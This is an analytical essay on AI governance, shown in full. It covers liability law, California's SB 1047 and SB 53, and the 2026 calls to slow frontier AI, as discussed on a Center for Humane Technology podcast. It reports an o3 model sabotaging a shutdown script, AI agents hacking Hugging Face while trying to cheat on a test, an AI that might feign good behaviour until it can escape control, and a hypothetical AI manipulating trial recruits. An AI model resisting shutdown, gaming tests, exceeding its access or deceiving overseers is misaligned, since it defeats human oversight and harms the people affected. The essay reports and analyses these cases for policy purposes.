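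CHT's better argument is that courts will settle these questions slowly, while a statute would let developers know their obligations in advance. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill along these lines that CHT endorsed. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over unsafe ones.

Liability also comes after the harm, when a company may have no money left to pay. But a company that expects to pay has a reason to fix the danger sooner, and the testing and disclosure duties CHT proposes would apply from the start.

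In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that reasonable care is too low a standard. When a driver hits someone, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might check that an AI company ran the usual tests and never consider whether it should have released the model at all. Weil would make developers of the most advanced systems pay for foreseeable harm even if they were careful, as the law already does with people who use dynamite or keep tigers.

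CHT's presumption does the opposite, protecting companies that follow recognized practice. That makes sense for hiring software, where testers know roughly what to look for. It is harder to defend for the most powerful models, because nobody yet knows which practices would make them safe.

Catastrophes are a further problem because a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance allow, so beyond that point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. His example is an AI that struggles to recruit patients for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining.

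Whether this would work depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose courts can collect at most $10 billion from a company. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could deter a loss of up to $10 trillion, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. With only ten near misses, the limit would be $100 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. He also warns that a more capable AI might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so near misses could well be rare for the systems that worry him most.

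Businesses have the opposite worry, that developers will pay for what their users do. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1047, the state bill on the largest models, would expose developers to significant liability for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This objection applies less to CHT's framework, which covers only foreseeable misuse and takes the cost of prevention into account. But people can misuse a general-purpose model in many ways, and CHT concedes in an endnote that foreseeability may be hard to prove. It suggests that Congress let regulators define foreseeability.

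### Safety budgets

Krista Ewing asked whether anyone was pressing health care and defense companies to publish their AI safety budgets, and neither host said. Raskin called such transparency necessary but insufficient. He said budget figures are "pretty fungible", so he would also want to know how companies spent the money and how the commitment was enforced. For example, a hospital group could move its existing cybersecurity staff into the AI safety budget and report a large increase without making any AI system safer.

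Harris then turned from companies that use AI to those that build it. He said Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, estimates that about 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI more powerful as into making it safe. He also repeated a guess from "someone else in our community" that 200 people in the world really work on AI safety, while 20,000 work on reaching artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI.

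Harris gave no source for either figure, and the second is only a ratio of 100 to 1. Both could be right if the people making AI more powerful spend 20 times as much per person, which is plausible because training large models takes a lot of computing power. But the figures depend heavily on who is counted, since far fewer people study catastrophic risks than would be included if everyone who tests chatbots for harmful answers were counted too. The figures are better treated as impressions of a large imbalance than as measurements.

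Harris also explained why the imbalance is hard to measure. Work on a nuclear weapon's locks makes it safer without making the explosion bigger. With AI the boundary is fuzzier, he said, because learning what dangerous things a model can do is part of making it both safer and more powerful. For example, researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A company could count the cost of that training as spending on either safety or capability. Regulators would learn more by asking about specific activities, such as which dangerous abilities a company tested for and what it found.

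### From SB 1047 to disclosure laws

SB 1047 would have required much more than disclosure. In the mid-2024 draft that the Assembly committee analyzed, it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It addressed harms including mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a model, be able to shut it down and, from 2028, get a certificate from an outside auditor. Legislators later amended the bill, but CSET's *California's Approach to AI Governance* still lists safety protocols, independent audits and incident reports among its requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

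CHT does not seem to have taken a public position on the bill. The notes for its September 2024 episode link to the bill's text without endorsing it, and CHT is not on the committee's list of registered supporters. Like the bill, CHT's framework covers testing and liability, but it would also let people sue over ordinary harms, such as being unfairly denied a loan.

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, the largest and most powerful systems (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, is much closer to what industry insiders had told Harris and Raskin they wanted. Raskin said in the episode that insiders ask for transparency "as a prerequisite for everything else", and Harris said a senior figure at a major AI company had suggested building a public movement around it. SB 53 requires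 frontier developers to publish transparency reports and send risk assessments to the state's emergency services office (Tech Policy Press, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*). Jefferson Public Radio (2025) counts it among the year's watered-down laws, because the vetoed version would have required safeguards and made developers potentially liable.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which Harris had called for in his answer to the young engineer Spencer Goodfellow. He wanted early signs of dangerous capabilities to reach people who could act on them, and thought this would work better alongside demonstrations for lawmakers. Employees can report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law to government authorities with protection from retaliation, according to Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which urged support for the bill. The law probably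 would not protect an engineer who reported that a chatbot was harming individual teenagers.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Under New York's RAISE Act, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits, which start in 2028, come closest to answering Raskin's objection to budget figures, because someone outside the company will check what it did.

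## The race between AI companies and whether it can be steered

Spencer Goodfellow accepted the argument of the 2023 talk but thought the market was still winning. He asked whether people like him should work at the big AI companies, go into government or campaign for safety standards, and he feared that speaking out early in a career would harm his prospects. Whistleblower protection was only part of Harris's answer.

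Harris said there was no single best place to be. He said many people in the industry agree with CHT but expect to be compromised or forced out if they say so. Raskin passed on advice from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, whom they had heard at a conference. Clark thought the most useful thing anyone could do was make the risks concrete. When CHT describes a future harm to Congress, someone else argues the opposite, and legislators go with the better argument or, as Harris put it, the better "vibes". Raskin asked Goodfellow to think about what demonstrations he could build. Harris added that people who can't build demonstrations could help outside groups build them.

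This advice is useful for someone outside a lab, but an employee usually can't give unreleased results to an outside group without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The hosts also did not say whether to take the job. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote in a post quoted in AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) that many safety researchers believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. But a conscientious employee does more good than a replacement only if the company listens. An engineer considering an offer could ask when a safety objection last changed a decision there.

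Employees can also speak out together. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Signing jointly partly addresses Goodfellow's fear for his career, although a junior engineer would still be easier to punish than these senior signatories.

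### Simulated and actual train wrecks

Clark's example of a good demonstration was a White House visit by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its staff brought test tubes to illustrate what a chatbot had taught them about making something very dangerous. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the visit took place in spring 2023 and that Gryphon's founder had been testing Anthropic's chatbot. Clark was therefore praising work his company had helped bring about. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included measures on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The visit may have contributed to these measures, but officials had worried about biological weapons for years.

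Harris also praised METR and Palisade Research, two nonprofits that test what AI models can do. He said that when a good paper shows that an AI can hack websites on its own, powerful people should quickly see a short video of it. He preferred governing by "simulated train wreck" to governing by actual train wreck, which he said is how the United States has historically regulated technology.

In 2025, Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. The result got plenty of press coverage but is hard to connect to any law. Skeptics can reply that the researchers set up the situation, and the rate on an artificial task is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

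An actual incident got a faster response. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were the attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed later that month. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

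So the real incident seems to have moved companies and the White House more than any demonstration had. But it started as a simulation, because the agents were taking a test when they attacked. Harris said in TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) that new evidence and tests had alarmed the chief executives and their scientists. Groups like METR also gave the companies something specific to promise, since a commitment to let evaluators in would have meant little if no experienced ones existed.

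### Why programmers resist standards

The co-founder of the "do no harm" framework had found that designers and project managers liked it but programmers mostly did not. Raskin blamed loss aversion, saying that standards now feel to programmers like losing a freedom. Surgeons and civil engineers know that lives depend on their work, he said, whereas he learned to code at home with nothing at stake. Programmers' power then grew a little each year, he said, so there was no single moment when coding obviously had to become a profession.

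Harris contrasted this with West Point, the US Army's academy, where he had recently spoken. Its cadets study moral character before the army gives them powerful weapons. He also mentioned *Red Asphalt*, a film that scares student drivers by showing them the results of bad driving.

Loss aversion may explain why programmers resent standards, but it doesn't explain why they can ignore them. Cadets and drivers can't, because the army can refuse a commission and the state can refuse a license. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it in 2019. Only 81 people had taken it, presumably because few employers or laws required the license. For other engineers, licensing often became compulsory after a disaster. Texas passed its law in 1937, months after a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school in New London. If software follows the same path,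 an actual train wreck of the kind Harris mentions may do more to establish professional standards than any framework.

### The Earth Species Project

Harris's main example of preventing a race was Raskin's work. The Earth Species Project had just released NatureLM-audio, an AI model that takes a recording of animals and answers typed questions about it, such as how many animals there are or how old they are. Raskin said it could give the Latin name of a species that wasn't in its training data. David Robinson and colleagues' 2024 paper on the model supports this, but the model named such species correctly only about 20% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing. Related species often sound alike and share the first half of their Latin names, which probably helped.

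Raskin also described crows in northern Spain that raise their young communally and have their own vocabulary for doing so. Researchers fit them with tiny backpacks that record their sounds and movements. Most adults call to the chicks when they arrive at the nest with food. One female whom the other adults dislike calls before she lands, feeds the chicks and leaves at once. Raskin said the project's models were starting to detect patterns like this, though he gave no measure of how well.

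The whale story comes from an experiment in Alaska that Brenda McCowan and colleagues published in 2023. They played a recorded call to a humpback named Twain, who answered for about 20 minutes. Observers judged that she was engaged at first, then became agitated, and finally lost interest. Raskin thought, but wasn't certain, that the recording was the whale's hello and her name. The researchers describe it as a contact call, which fits "hello", but they did not show that it was a name. AI was not used to compose the call, but Twain's agitation still supports Raskin's worry about playing animals sounds that no one yet understands.

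A technology for talking to animals creates a responsibility to use it carefully, under the first of the three laws, and could start a race, under the second. Raskin feared that poachers would use it to lure animals, factory farms to keep them calm, and tour operators to attract them for tourists. He wanted norms, laws and international treaties, a "Geneva Convention for cross species communication", before anyone had a strong incentive to break them. Harris asked listeners to imagine Mark Zuckerberg doing the same for social media in 2007, by gathering his rivals and the government to agree on limits. He called Raskin a living example that such coordination is possible.

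Raskin had shown only that someone can try early. He had no treaty, and his project, a nonprofit, gives up much less by holding back than Facebook would have. Hunting law is better evidence for his case. The United States has long banned hunters from using recorded or electronically amplified calls for most migratory game birds, even though the calls work. Wardens can enforce that rule in a marsh, but they would find it harder to stop a poacher using a downloaded model in a remote forest.

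### Designer babies and blinding lasers

Harris gave two more precedents when Jason asked about hope. One was germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. Harris said that the three laws predict a race to produce super-smart children, but that people held back because engineering humans violated something sacred.

The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, forbids such changes, but only about 30 countries have ratified it, and neither the United States nor China is among them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. By 2025, American start-ups were openly working on embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million to study whether editing could safely prevent disease, and the Wall Street Journal reported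 that Altman was among its backers.

The taboo has therefore lasted, with one known violation, but it hasn't been tested much, because nobody knows how to make the super-smart child that countries were supposed to race for. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, and editing can damage an embryo's other genes. The second law applies only to technologies that confer power, and embryo editing doesn't confer that power yet.

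The laser treaty is a stronger precedent because the weapon already worked. Delegates adopted the treaty in Vienna in October 1995, though Harris thought it was signed in Geneva. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, as well as their transfer. A Chinese manufacturer was already marketing one, the ZM-87, in 1995, so Harris was wrong to say in the Center for Humane Technology's 2025 question-and-answer episode that "we have not built" such weapons. The correction strengthens his argument, because it means countries gave up something they could make. But they gave up little, since armies had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier and the treaty let them keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

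### Why AI may be harder

Harris himself gave the best argument that AI is different from blinding lasers, which no general thought would bring permanent power over everyone else. In the 2025 episode, he described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, attracts users, raises money from investors, and spends it on researchers and chips. The company then uses these and its users' data to train the next model. If its leaders believe that the winner of the race will have permanent power over everyone else, he said, they will accept lawsuits and social harm as collateral damage.

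Restrictions on AI may also be harder to verify. An inspector can see what a laser weapon is for, but the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model. But training the most powerful models takes huge data centers, which are much harder to hide than a clinic that edits embryos. Better training methods could reduce this advantage for inspectors by letting developers do more with fewer chips.

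The race also involves China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that stopping AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. The answers matter a great deal for Harris's case, because a country can slow down without much risk if a six-month lead brings little military advantage, but if it brings dominance, slowing down is risky and both sides have a strong incentive to cheat on an agreement.

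### Steering and stopping

"We are not for stopping AI, we are for steering AI," Harris told listeners. He wanted steering to excite the smartest engineers of their generation, as SpaceX had done with its rocket catch, and did not want the mood to be "safety, slow it all down, careful, careful". The comparison supports more caution than he drew from it, because SpaceX's engineers could steer safely partly because they could decide not to land. On the next flight, a month before the episode, SpaceX called off the catch and sent the rocket's booster into the sea.

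Both hosts had once asked AI companies to slow down. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if companies would not agree to one. OODA Loop's copy of the signatory list includes Raskin, and EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* lists Harris. The letter said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general, so signing it did not contradict Harris's later slogan, but it is harder to reconcile with his dislike of slowing down. The letter also listed germline modification among the technologies that society had paused, the same precedent Harris used in 2024.

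By 2025 Harris was more willing to talk about stopping the development of at least one kind of AI. He wanted people to be able to refuse superintelligence that nobody knows how to control until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. His wording closely matches a public statement from October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans.

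*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes the same demand and adds strong public support as a second condition. It would also forbid AI systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) names Harris as an individual supporter but does not mention CHT among the organizations. CHT's own principles, listed on its *The AI Doc* page, are milder and call for internationally agreed limits on AI.

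Harris could reasonably say that steering AI includes refusing to develop some kinds of it. Most AI development would continue under the declaration, which calls for controllable tools that help people. But the declaration does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how many dissenters would prevent one. If the required consensus can never be reached, the prohibition on superintelligence would be permanent, and steering superintelligence would mean stopping its development.

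### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei's September essay went further on speed than Harris had in 2024. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

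Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He did not want to halt training.

He also argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair criticism of a pause meant for safety research. But the pause proposed in the letter that Harris and Raskin signed was also meant to allow time to set up regulators, audits and liability rules, and governments could have started on those without better models.

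Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favorably, but public agreement does not in itself slow development. Altman's firm commitment was to admit evaluators, who can report a problem without limiting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, suggested that everyone slow down. Amodei may be sincere, but a shared limit on the pace of development could still protect Anthropic's lead.

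On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce what subscribers get for their money. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals arranging a slowdown among themselves, but not to one company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. They cite the July employee statement as an early sign of such an arrangement. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one.

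The suit points to a problem that the third law leaves out. Under that law, a race without coordination ends in tragedy, but coordination between rivals often hurts everyone else, which is why antitrust law exists. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said companies need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. A law that limited every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

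Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and his talks with Chinese president Xi Jinping have produced only modest results. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House on September 24 while Trump resisted curbs. They did agree to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei describes it as a hotline for reporting incidents. It could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require either to slow down.

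The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, when Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

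Raskin explained in the 2025 episode why such a promise is hard to keep. A drone that has to wait for a person's decision will lose to one that doesn't. An enemy also can't easily tell whether a person approved a strike, so each side would have to trust the other or accept inspections of its weapons. Harris was more optimistic in September 2026, when he told TMZ that the United States and China could still come together on AI, and that other countries could force them to.
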